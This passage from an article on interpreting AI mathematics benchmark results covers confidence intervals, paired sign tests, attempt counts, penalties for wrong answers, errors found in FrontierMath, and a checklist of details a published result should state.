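| Result | Observed solve rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 2 of 68 | 3% | 1–10% |
| 0 of 68 | 0% | 0–5% |

The problems in a benchmark are never quite a random sample. First Proof used problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, so its results are weaker evidence about research that needs longer arguments. Seven of the 68 Erdős problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably solve all seven, so the benchmark provides somewhat less independent evidence than 68 unrelated problems would.

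Overlapping intervals do not show that two systems are equally good, especially when both attempted the same problems. A paired test uses that information. The sign test ignores the problems that both systems solved or both failed, and asks how surprising the rest would be if each were equally likely to favour either system. Suppose the second system solves everything the first does plus two more. The chance that both differences favour the same system is

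2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

A gap this one-sided would arise by chance half the time. The actual result was slightly weaker, because ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved, which gives p = 0.625.

GPT-6 Astra left only three problems unsolved, so even a perfect ten by ProofCouncil would have given p = 0.25, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six problems on which the two results differ, all in the same direction. A high p-value here means that ten problems are too few to tell whether the scaffold makes a difference.

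GPT-6 Astra's lead in FrontierMath Erdős is also not statistically significant. It solved two problems that each of the other models failed, so the sign test again gives p = 0.5. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* likewise described the difference as not statistically significant when GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem out of 48.

### More problems or more runs?

If the October pattern held on a larger set, ProofCouncil would win on 30% of the problems and lose on 10%. With 50 problems, that would be 15 wins and 5 losses, which would give p = 0.04. With 100 problems, p would be about 0.002.

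Repeating the same ten problems would help less than adding new ones. Suppose a system always solves six of them, never solves two, and solves the last two half the time. Its average score is 70%, and luck typically moves the score of a single run by about 7 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 2 points. But the ten problems are themselves a sample, so one run's score has a standard error of about 14 points as an estimate of the system's solve rate on new problems. Extra runs on the same ten problems could reduce that error only to about 13 points, while one run on 20 problems would reduce it to about 10.

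Repeated runs are better at showing whether success on a particular problem was luck. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffold configurations. The table includes the original attempts.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
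| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300 per solution, so its two successes in the benchmark were not lucky. It also wasn't repeating one memorised argument, since Adamczewski and Bloom found, on a first reading, three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four to problem 126.

Larger budgets raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so more attempts under the original limit would have added nothing in these runs. The model also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. Altogether the attempts cost over $220,000.

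### One attempt, two rollouts and 128 attempts

GPT-6 Astra's result could be reported as 3%, counting only the benchmark run, or as 7%, counting every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom report the two figures separately and treat only the 3% as a score.

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker identifies any success. Its expected score is 2% with one attempt, 4% with two and 92% with 128. If a table listed these scores in one column, readers could mistake them for the scores of three very different models.

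Rollouts are also hard to compare because they vary so much in size. On LEAP's Basic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about four times as many problems with up to two rollouts of the full scaffold as with 128 single attempts, but one rollout can include far more work than one attempt. A table of results should therefore state how many attempts each system had, what one attempt included and what it cost. A graph of solve rate against spending would be even better.

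A user can match a model's pass@128 score in practice only if Lean, or another checker that doesn't need the benchmark's stored answers, can identify the successful attempt.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Scoring rules affect how often a system should answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer earns zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds

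L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a system should always guess. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if a wrong answer loses four, it should be more than 80% sure. First Proof's October round penalised wrong answers. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, wrong and missing answers both score zero, and the model is given this rule in its prompt. Guessing when unsure is sensible under those rules, so a system's wrong answers are weak evidence of how it would behave if mistakes were penalised.

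Consider two systems tested on 100 problems.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 | 50 |
| Right answers | 60 | 45 |
| Solve rate | 60% | 45% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 45 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | 20 | 40 |

System X wins without a penalty and loses with one. The ranking changes when the penalty is about 0.43 points, and nobody can choose the right penalty for every user. If a report gives the solve rate S and the precision P, readers can calculate the average score per problem for any penalty they like:

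S − L(S/P − S)

The score alone does not show how often a system answers or how often its answers are right. If each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, a score of zero could come from a system that never answers, or from one that gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones.

On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra had a solve rate of 3% and, assuming the Lean statements are correct, a precision of 100%, because the checker accepted only correct proofs.

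A proof's usefulness depends on its exposition as well as its correctness. In October, First Proof's reviewers gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

### Errors in the benchmark

Errors turned out to be common in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older benchmark of problems whose answers a program can compare. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

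In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1-4. It released a corrected version on 12 June, by which time it had found errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

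Some of these faults had already been found one at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two from January 2026. The first was an error in the grader, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. The second was an error in the problem statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10%, and only two settings of GPT-5.2 solved the new version. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points, because the set had 48 problems.

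The difference between scores on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath does not measure the effect of the correction, because the scores come from different models and the newer ones are stronger. On the original version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4.

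A rough calculation shows how large that effect could have been. Nineteen of the 50 old Tier 4 problems were faulty. If the grader rejected every right answer to those, a perfect model would have scored 62%. Models that could solve 88% and 75% of sound problems would have scored about 55% and 47%, narrowing the gap between them from 13 points to 8.

Remaining errors in a benchmark matter more when models score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which leaves about one problem unsolved. A single faulty reference answer that the review missed could explain that failure.

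### What a result has to state

Missing details made an early FrontierMath result impossible to interpret. OpenAI announced two scores for its model o3-mini, at most 10% and at least 25%, while Epoch AI's test gave 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI said they did not know whether the higher score came from more computation, tools, a scaffold, majority voting or some combination. Epoch AI later added that OpenAI might have used a different subset of the problems.

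To avoid this, a published result should state:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort, its training cutoff and the date of the test;
- the scaffold's code and prompts, including its tools, its memory, any other models it calls and any human help;
- the version of the problem set, how someone chose the problems, and who had access to them beforehand (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it);
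- the number of attempts per problem, what one attempt includes, and how the system chose its final answer;
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and the actual cost including failures (Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded it);
- which checks ran inside the loop, what graded the final answer, and who confirmed that any formal statements were correct;
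- the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers, with technical failures listed separately (Grok 4 scored 2% on the old Tier 4 in a run where API errors affected 8 of the 48 problems);
- the outcome on each problem, so that others can calculate intervals, run paired tests and rescore the results if a problem proves faulty.
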